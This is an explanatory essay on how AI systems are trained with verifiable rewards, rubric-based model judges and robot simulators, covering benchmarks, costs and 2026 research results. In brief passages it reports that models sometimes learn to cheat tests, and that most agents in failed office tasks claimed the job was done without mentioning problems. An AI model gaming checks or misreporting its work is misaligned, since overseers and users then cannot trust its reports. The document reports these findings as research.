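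Agents do much worse on long tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using information scattered across receipts, emails and a bank account, and a new email changes the task partway through. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person two minutes, but completed only 20.6% of the long workflows. By late November, the benchmark tracker Steel.dev listed 32.0% as the highest completion rate, achieved by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41.7%, but on modified tasks with modified grading.

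Other published scores are much higher. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but this is a partial score and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that an agent passes, while full completion requires passing all of them, about 27 per task.

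This record supports Patel only in part. The OSWorld team built its own versions of 31 web services because live sites change their layout, block bots and can't be returned to an earlier state, which is very close to Patel's complaint. But Kourabi and Patel reported in January that OpenAI had already bought hundreds of cloned websites, so copies existed during the period that Patel described as slow. The agents also failed on the long workflows for reasons that had little to do with awkward websites. They forgot stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. They used under 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors.

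Long tasks are also harder to practice on repeatedly, because each attempt costs more. Steel.dev puts the price of running GPT-5.5 through all 108 workflows at about $2,750, or $25 per attempt, so eight attempts at one task would cost about $200. An attempt at one of Artificial Analysis' office tasks with GPT-6.1 Terra costs $0.17. A lab pays less than these customer prices to run its own models, but the gap between $25 and $0.17 is large enough to limit practice on long tasks even when perfect copies are available.

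Partial scores could make this practice more productive. If eight attempts all fail but pass different numbers of checkpoints, GRPO can still compare them. Wei's graded score is useful for this reason, although checkpoints need careful design. OSWorld gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the waypoints, an agent could get credit for a driving route.

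### What it costs to build a checkable task

Running a test costs little, but building a task with a good test is often expensive. According to Kourabi and Patel, a cloned website for training agents often costs around $20,000, so 300 would cost $6 million, though labs can reuse the sites for later models. More than 35 companies now sell training environments. Demand for code is very strong, and the two analysts believe it is leading buyers to acquire defunct start-ups partly for their private code repositories.

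Old code is valuable because it contains real problems with known fixes. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from about 30,000 projects. A language model works out how to install each project. Software then runs the project's tests with and without the human programmer's fix. A task is kept only if at least one test fails without the fix, every failing test passes with it, and no other test breaks. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remain, less than 5% of the starting number. SWE-smith gets more tasks from each codebase by planting bugs in working code and keeping the bugs that make a test fail. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

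Professional work rarely leaves behind such convenient material. Labs hire lawyers, doctors and finance specialists to design tasks, write expected solutions and decide what counts as success. For OSWorld 2.0, trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, and two people then checked each task by completing it from start to finish. The team also asked a language model for ideas, but its proposals tended to include unrealistic files, combine unrelated steps and leave loopholes in the grading. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes how OpenAI worked directly with a maker of contract software to turn contracting workflows into training tasks.

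RLVR therefore still needs a lot of human labour. The InstructGPT contractors wrote and ranked answers, while many of their successors build tasks and decide how to mark them. A well-built task can then be used to score any number of attempts.

It is harder to establish how much computing goes into RL. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team used about 5% as much computing for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They thought Google had increased its post-training for Gemini 3 but still used less than other labs. OpenAI apparently relied on post-training far more. By their account, its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models were all built on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. These are outsiders' estimates for models that have since been replaced, and they cover all post-training,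 so they give only a rough idea of the share of computing used for RLVR today.

### Mathematics and software in 2026

The best evidence for the view comes from mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and carries a million-dollar prize.

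There have been other successes. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check.

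Software has a similar advantage when a model's work can be checked against a finished program. Patel recommends a coding training task in which a model rebuilds an application and the developer runs both versions to compare what they do. Working out how a program functions without seeing its source code used to be slow, specialised work. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, which tests this skill, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

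These successes use checks at different stages, though people often cite them all as evidence for RLVR. A check used in training changes the model and has to run automatically on a huge number of attempts. AlphaEvolve instead uses its check during a search, where the scores determine which candidates to improve but the language model's weights stay the same. A check that confirms a finished result needs to happen only once, and human experts can take months over it.

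No answer key existed for the Navier–Stokes problem, so nobody could have trained a model on it the way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on competition problems. The model must have learned the skill largely from other tasks. That is good news for people who hope RLVR generalises, but it makes the link between the check and the success less direct than in Wei's hexagon example. Developers could have scored proofs in training with a formal proof checker, by the final answer alone, or by having another model read the argument. If they mostly used another model, the mathematics results would also be evidence for trained judges.

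Formal proof is the clearest case of checking at every stage. Formalizing a proof means writing it in a language so exact that a program can verify each step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The proof checker can reject a bad step immediately and certify the complete proof afterwards. It could also supply rewards in training.

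### Is proof the main part of mathematics?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), accepts that AI is automating proof but thinks the most important work is deciding what to prove. There are more possible one-line statements than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that proved each true one in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through the list. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

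Ord sees little evidence that AI can do this, and he notes that there is no good benchmark or verifiable reward for it. He also argues from information theory that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the resulting theorem except one bit, the answer, so finding the right question can be half the work or more. But the amount of information in an answer is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and whether it is true is a single bit, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

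His other example is harder to dismiss. He argues that the greatest advances opened new fields, such as probability theory or the geometry of curved spaces, and gave people new concepts. Nobody has a program that can check whether a new concept will be fruitful, and finding out may take decades.

Patel replies that AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This fairly suggests that well-defined problems can take a model far, but it doesn't show that AI can find such problems itself. Patel's stronger reply is that asking good questions matters more in some fields than in others. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth relatively little to them. AI developers mostly want to know which training method works better, and they can measure that, so they would gain a great deal from a machine that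 tried thousands of ideas, even without much taste in choosing them.

Ord and Wei disagree less than they seem to. Wei also predicts that AI will be much better at tasks people can verify. Ord adds that much of a field can consist of tasks people can't verify, even in mathematics, which has better checks than almost any other subject.

### When checking is harder than making

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the starting assumption that checking a solution is easier than producing one. This belief comes largely from computer science, where people study NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth argues that checking is bound to look easy in this sample because the problems were selected for being easy to check.

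His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but checking whether a program halts can be impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

Several commenters thought that this proved little about real work. Someone who receives a program and can't tell whether it halts can ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it halts. Wentworth answered that this fails when the maker is trying to fool the checker. He gave the example of computer security, where it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a given piece of software is secure. One critic countered that a specific security flaw is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, by carrying out the attack. Another commenter noted that confirming one flaw after another never establishes that none are left.

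The commenters' remedy often works for training because developers choose the tasks and can require answers in a form that a program can check, as they do with formal proofs. Wentworth's objection is stronger for ordinary code. Tests try a program on only some inputs, and training in effect searches for any code that passes, so models sometimes learn to cheat the tests.

Wei already concedes that some tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wentworth's argument therefore doesn't contradict the law for tasks that are easy to verify, but it undermines the hope that most valuable tasks will be among them.

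### Checkable tasks that models still fail

The best models still fail many tasks that a program can mark, which suggests that verifiability is not enough. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on the command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Agents still fail to complete most of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, even though programs do nearly 90% of the scoring.

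Wei can answer that the law sets no date for any particular task, and the scores are rising quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 37.3% on Terminal-Bench and 18.1% on AutomationBench. But a law that allows any amount of delay is difficult to test. The forecast of "the next few years" is more useful because it could prove wrong.

The cybersecurity results fit the view less well. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new version from vulnerabilities discovered in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The new tasks may be harder, but both versions use the same kind of check, so ease of checking can't explain the difference.

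Models also remain poor at checking their own work. Artificial Analysis looked at 400 finished office attempts that had lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the job as done without mentioning any problem. The grading program caught these errors because somebody had worked out in advance what the finished file should contain, which nobody has done in most offices. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

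## The view that trained judges can replace automatic checks

Most office work has no single correct answer, but an experienced manager can usually tell a good report from a bad one. Some researchers think a model can learn to do the same, faster than a person, and that its scores can train other models wherever no program can check the result. Such a trained judge may be a reward model trained on human choices, a language model given a list of criteria, or a model that scores video of a robot.

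Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, gives research reports, flight bookings and refunds as examples. A program can confirm that a refund went through, but not that the agent handled the customer well. People can often tell afterwards whether an agent did well, even though they couldn't have written the scoring rule beforehand.

Like verifier's law, this argument relies on judging being easier than doing, but it extends the idea to work that no program can check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on short stories. A small language model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred these picks to the small model's ordinary stories more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with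 the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. These models could recognise better writing than they usually produced, at least by the standards of another language model.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. According to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a rubric for language models should divide quality into separate criteria that a marker can check one at a time, with results another marker could reproduce.

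In rubric-based training, each prompt usually has its own rubric. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the software turns the marks into a number:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the example of a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the body. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the problem too fast is risky. The full rubric has seven criteria. Three of them are enough to show the calculation, using the weights that the researchers gave to "essential" (1.0), "important" (0.7) and "optional" (0.3) criteria. Suppose the model writes four answers:

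| Answer | Recommends about 150 mEq (1.0) | Explains why the first dose is only partial (0.7) | Notes that the acidosis is severe (0.3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 | +1.11 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 | +0.48 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 | 0 |
| D | No | No | No | 0 | −1.59 |

An automatic check of the dose would give A and B the same score, and C and D the same score, whereas the rubric gives all four different scores. Even if every answer had got the dose wrong, the rubric could still have given higher scores to those with better explanations. Training with a rubric that has a single criterion a program can check is ordinary RLVR, so supporters see rubrics as a generalisation of automatic checks.

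Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, but makes it harder to see why an answer lost points. The weights mattered little. In one test, a model scored 38.8% when trained without the importance labels and 37.2% when trained with them. Cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

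### First gains in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, assembled about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science. Language models used reference answers to write a rubric for each prompt, with an average of 7.5 criteria. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

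The main baseline used the same judge without a rubric, scoring each answer directly from 1 to 10. The best rubric-trained model beat it by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the larger gain may partly reflect that model's biases. The smaller gain is more convincing because the science questions have fixed answers.

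A separate experiment shows where the improvement came from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000:

| What the training used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's direct score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
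| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points to the direct score, and using both added 12. A model given a good answer could write a rubric about as useful as the physicians', but its rubrics were noticeably weaker without that answer. Rubrics therefore save experts a great deal of marking, but someone still has to know what a good answer looks like. Generic criteria applied to every prompt, such as "the response is concise", also did worse than criteria written for each question.

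### Adding experts, comparisons and more judges

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard tried to make the most of a few hours of expert time. They trained a policy to rewrite a user's question into a better search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the user's meaning, and checked the judge's scores against the experts' labels before training.

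With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups of eight rewrites had any difference in score for GRPO to use. A graded reward based on the search results raised this to 41.4%, but the trained policy did no better than searching with the user's original words. Both put a correct passage in the top three results 71.9% of the time. Adding the expert rubric raised the trained policy's figure to 74.0%, so a finer score evidently helps only if it rewards the right things. But the gain of about two points is modest, and the test used general-knowledge questions with known answers, which are much easier to score than the financial questions the team had in mind.

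The choice of judge also affects how well the trained model performs. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different judges, using the medical rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending only on the judge. Different judges produced better results on different kinds of conversation, so combining them might help.

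Simply averaging two judges did not help. The result, 0.307, fell between what the two had achieved separately (0.296 and 0.338). Two changes made the panel useful. The first takes account of each judge's confidence. A judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the software reads the probability it assigned to each rating:

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on 3. Its average is 3.9 and its confidence is 0.92. Another splits evenly between 2 and 4, for an average of 3.0 and a confidence of 0.5. The average weighted by confidence is 3.6, closer to the more confident judge's average. The second change drops an answer from the update when the judges differ by more than about 1.2 points on this scale.

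With both changes, a panel of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. It still ranked first when a model from outside the panel regraded the answers. In science, the gain from 0.406 to 0.412 was not statistically significant. The method is also sensitive to the cut-off. With another pair of judges, a slightly stricter or looser cut-off gave worse results than dropping nothing.

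For matters of taste, comparing answers seems to work better than scoring them separately. In the method of Motwani and colleagues, the original version of the model compares every pair of answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, and the newest always gets half the total weight. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

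Replacing the comparisons with separate scores cut the model's win rate on one fiction test from 73.9% to 55.7%. On HealthBench, the same change reduced the gain only from 14.6% to 13.4%. The researchers say this is because health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can tell whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer, but the clarity of a story's plot is a matter of degree.

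### Judges that watch robots

Judging a robot's performance requires visual input. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can use a video of an attempt and the instruction to judge whether the robot succeeded or how far it got. Failures to train the model on are hard to find because most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, turned the successes into failures. They kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove became a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short, so the robot appeared to stop partway through. Another model checked the new labels and rejected those that did not fit. With some real failures added, this gave about 45,000 training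 examples, each scored from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

Without the invented failures, the 4-billion-parameter judge's average error across a wide range of robots rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the five-point scale. The 8-billion-parameter version had an error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.69, while Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was trained specifically for robotics, had an error of 0.91. Accuracy varied a lot between robots, and for one two-armed robot even the best judge's error was 1.39.

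The researchers then used these scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks. For comparison, a person marked each attempt as a success or failure. They tested each resulting policy 20 times:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
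| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward gave most of the benefit of human scoring on the drawer task, where the two differed by only two trials out of 20, and about two thirds of the benefit on the toy task. The difference in error between RoboReward and Gemini looked small but had a large effect on what the robot learned.

A score at the end of an attempt gives little information about individual movements. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to estimate progress at every frame. For a successful demonstration, the label is the share of the video that has passed, so the halfway frame is labeled 50%. These labels are crude because robots don't progress at a constant speed, and they don't work for failed attempts, where the robot may pick something up and then drop it.

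Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons. It sees two videos and predicts which one better carries out the instruction. The researchers can produce these pairs without new human labels:

- They pair a success with a failure at the same task, even if nobody has scored the failure.
- They pair videos of two different tasks and give the instruction for only one of them.
- They play part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

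The training data contains over a million attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot. The team tested the judge on scenes absent from that data by measuring how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance. A version trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The RoboReward models scored 0.47 and 0.50.

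The team also used Robometer to train a robot arm. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% when a RoboReward model supplied the scores. On a task with two stages, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. The experiments didn't include human scoring for comparison, so they don't show how much room for improvement remains.

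### What a judge costs

Language models grade work for a small fraction of what people charge. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, each expert cost about $1.50 per task. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models give 5,003 verdicts on individual criteria. The fastest, Jev, picks from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. It cost 6.3 cents for the whole set and took 29 seconds. Three ordinary language models cost roughly $2 to $20, or 29 to 325 times as much, and took 14 to 105 minutes.

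At these prices, developers could afford to mark every answer in a training run. Sixteen answers to each of 20,000 prompts, with 7.5 criteria per prompt, require 2.4 million verdicts. These would cost about $30 with Jev and between $900 and $10,000 with the other three models. A person who needed only a minute for each answer would take more than 5,000 hours.

Writing the criteria is a separate expense. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took an average of 17.7 minutes per rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. A language model wrote one for two cents. For 20,000 prompts, the rubrics would cost $590,000 from clinicians and $400 from the model, which explains why researchers are keen to have models write them.

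The savings are smaller for robots. Robometer ended attempts and scored them automatically, but people still had to put the objects back. Someone already standing by the robot can mark success or failure in a second or two.

### Where judges agree with people

On yes-or-no criteria, good judges often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *SLR-Eval* (2026) found this for software specifications, *PRBench* (2025) for legal and financial questions, and *FinResearchBench II* (2026) for financial reports. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found much less consistent results on everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

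| Work judged | Measure | Judge with a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software specifications | Same verdict | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Financial reports | Same verdict | 84.8% | 81.1% |
| Law and finance answers | Agreement beyond chance | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Indian languages: meeting the task's requirements | Correlation | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Indian languages: natural use of language | Correlation | 0.21 | 0.36 |
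| Indian languages: made-up content | Correlation | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Mukherjee and colleagues used the same answers, five judges and three human raters for all three of their criteria. The judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on the one criterion with a verifiable answer, but only 58% and 66% on the two that the researchers class as subjective. One of those two, whether an answer contains made-up content, is largely a question of fact, so the judges may have done worse partly because they don't know enough about life in India.

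Judges also have trouble with partial credit. When *ResearchRubrics* (2025) let them mark a criterion as partly met, their agreement with people fell by about 20 percentage points. The ordinary language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested gave the same rating as human raters on only 14 to 30% of criteria for learners' essays, while individual raters matched their colleagues 51% of the time. The models disagreed with people partly because they were stricter. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so being equally strict with every answer does no harm, but ranking the answers wrongly does.

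Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve these problems, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong but most confident, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 50% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that larger panels moved towards the judges' shared view, not the human one. Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning. In *FinResearchBench II*, human experts also disagreed on 60% of the items that split a panel of three models. Dropping those items removes some doubtful scores from training, but it doesn't remove the mistakes that all the judges share.

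## The view that simulators can supply the feedback

A model that scores robot video must infer from images whether a cup reached the shelf. In a simulator, a program that imitates the robot and its surroundings, developers can read the cup's position directly. Simulated attempts are also easy to repeat. Some researchers conclude that robots should do most of their practice in simulation, much as coding models practise in sandboxes.

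In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models. Those models first imitated large amounts of web text, then more carefully chosen examples, and since 2024 developers have added large-scale RL. Vedder argues that imitation alone left the models confidently wrong. When a model doesn't know an answer, a confident guess usually looks more like the correct text than an admission of ignorance does, so imitation favours the guess. RL scores the finished attempt, so a model that guesses wrongly and can't recover scores badly.

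Vedder places robots somewhere between the two imitation stages. No web-scale collection of robot movements exists to copy, so companies pay people to demonstrate tasks and correct the robot's mistakes. Vedder thinks it is untenable to keep doing this for every new task until the robot is reliable, and has "a high degree of confidence" that RL in simulators built from real scenes will win out. These would be conventional simulators, which calculate motion from the laws of physics, not models trained to predict video.

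Simulators are less faithful test environments for robots than sandboxes are for coding models. A coding model's sandbox is a real computer, so code that runs there will usually run elsewhere. A simulated robot only approximates the real one, and a policy trained on it often does worse on hardware, a loss researchers call the sim-to-real gap.

### How a simulator trains a robot

At each tiny time step, a physics engine calculates the forces from motors, gravity and contact, then updates the position and speed of every object. A short piece of code can turn those numbers into a reward. For the instruction "put the spoon on the napkin", the code might check that the spoon is resting on the napkin and that the gripper has let go. *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Robot VLAs with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a pass-or-fail rule of this kind.

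The reward can also combine several terms. When the robot maker Figure taught its humanoid to walk, these included how closely the robot kept to the requested speed, how much power it used and how well its gait matched recordings of people walking.

The policy will fail on a real robot if it relies on details that the simulator got wrong. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated copy slightly different physics. Training then maximises

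average over random settings w of (expected reward in a simulator with settings w)

where w might include friction, mass and the delay before a motor responds.

A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose two fingers hold up a 200-gram object by squeezing it from both sides. The object stays up if

grip force ≥ mass × 9.81 / (2 × friction coefficient)

In a simulator with the friction coefficient fixed at 0.8, a grip of 1.2 newtons is enough to hold an object. If the real object is more slippery, with a coefficient of 0.4, it needs 2.5 newtons, and a robot trained in that simulator drops it. A policy trained with coefficients from 0.3 to 1.0 learns to squeeze with about 3.3 newtons, which holds the object across that range. But it squeezes most objects harder than necessary and might crush a soft one. This randomisation also helps only with properties that somebody thought to vary.

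A policy can be less cautious if it can infer the conditions it is in. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) explain a two-stage method for walking robots. A teacher policy first learns by RL with access to quantities that a real robot can't measure directly, such as the friction of the ground and the forces disturbing the robot. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the robot's recent joint angles and motion-sensor readings. A slipping foot affects those readings, so the student can learn to respond to a slippery floor without a direct measurement of friction.

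### Walking

Simulation has been most successful for walking. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a policy for a four-legged robot by running thousands of simulated copies of the robot on a single GPU. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground. They then transferred the policy to the real robot.

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method for a humanoid. Thousands of simulated robots, each with different physical properties, practised on varied terrain and coped with trips, slips and shoves. The company says it simulated years of experience in a few hours. This is plausible, since even at normal speed 4,000 copies would collect 1.4 years of walking in three hours. Ten real robots then walked using the same policy without further training. A fast control loop on each robot corrected for errors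 in the simulated motors, so the policy did not have to compensate for every difference between simulation and reality. Figure did not publish how often the robots fell.

Rudin, who now runs Flexion Robotics, still considers locomotion far from solved. In TWIML AI's podcast episode *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), Rudin says that adding vision introduces noise and makes transfer from simulation much harder. For a robot that walks by feel, the simulator has to model the joints and contact with the ground realistically. If the robot also uses cameras, the simulated images have to prepare it for real ones.

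### Handling objects

Results for handling objects came later. Choi and colleagues, at Horizon Robotics, started with a VLA trained by imitation on real robot data. They had GPT-4o turn task descriptions into scene plans, and a 3D generator built the objects and backgrounds. An automated check removed physically implausible scenes. The VLA then practised in 100 of these scenes under randomised conditions for five days on eight GPUs.

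In simulation, training raised the policy's success rate from 9.7% to 79.8%. The team then ran 240 trials on a real arm, half with the original policy and half with the trained one, and success rose from 21.7% to 75%. Bad grasps and drops affected 66.7% of the original policy's trials and 18.3% of the trained policy's. The trained policy also put a screwdriver where instructed in five of ten attempts, compared with none of ten for the original, though no screwdriver had appeared in the simulated training.

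The researchers also varied the number of training scenes:

| Training scenes | Success in those scenes | Success in new simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

A policy that practised in one scene mostly learned to handle that scene. Practising in more scenes improved performance in unfamiliar ones, although the benefit had nearly levelled off by 25 scenes. Success in the training scenes fell as their number grew, because the researchers kept the amount of practice per update fixed and each scene got a smaller share.

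This is good evidence that simulated practice can improve real handling, but every task was to pick up one object and place it on another. The scene generator could not yet reliably produce objects such as drawers and tools, which richer tasks need. The method also depended on earlier imitation to produce the first successes.

### Why contact, soft objects and vision are harder

In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a Sequoia Capital podcast from late 2025, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence explained why walking transfers from simulation more easily than handling objects does. For walking, the main problem is modelling the robot's own body, which engineers have to do only once, whereas handling objects depends mainly on how the world responds, so they would need to model every object the robot might touch. Hausman said that RL in simulation had not yet been as successful for handling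 objects. Paxton (2026) still agreed in September, in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, even though Choi and colleagues had published their results in March.

Contact also magnifies small errors. A robot that steps a few millimetres to one side usually keeps walking, but a gripper that is a few millimetres off may miss the object or hit the table. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) calls this the "last centimeter gap", which remains even after domain randomisation. When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, a robot with a rigid gripper lifted the object in only 36.7% of attempts and made a safety stop in 53.3%. With a gripper that could bend slightly, it lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts and made a safety stop in 16.7%. Both grippers used the same policy, which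 had been trained only with rigid objects in simulation. Better hardware can make up for some of a simulator's errors.

Soft objects are hard to simulate because they can bend in many ways. The engine has to track the shape of a cable or towel as well as its position, and the result depends on stiffness and friction that nobody has measured. Simulating them also takes a lot of computing. In the surgical simulator described earlier, a soft-body task ran about 230 times slower than pole balancing.

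### Does simulated success predict real success?

A simulator can be wrong about how often a robot succeeds and still help developers if it ranks policies correctly. Researchers test this by running the same policies in simulation and on hardware. They usually report Pearson's correlation, r, which equals 1 when the simulated scores rise in a straight line with the real ones. But *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that r can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and that it doesn't directly measure whether the ranking is correct.

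Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how far a simulator's ranking of policies departs from their order by real success. According to *SimFoundry* (2026), each policy is given a value, which is the largest difference in real success between it and any other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, or zero if there are none. MMRV is the average of these values over all the policies.

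Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 50% and 60% of real attempts, and in 10%, 45% and 40% of simulated ones. The correlation is high, at 0.93, but a developer who relied on the simulator would choose the second policy when the third is better. The simulator ranks these two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 10 points, so MMRV is (0 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 6.7 points.

Several recent projects report high correlations. *WorldComposer* (2026) tested generated scenes that resemble real ones, and *DREAM* (2026) tested reconstructions of real scenes. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) are large collections of simulated tasks.

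| Simulator | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldComposer* | Four policies on three tasks | 0.91 |
| *DREAM* | Three policies on each of two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | General handling tasks | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | All tasks, including ones that need precision | 0.74 |

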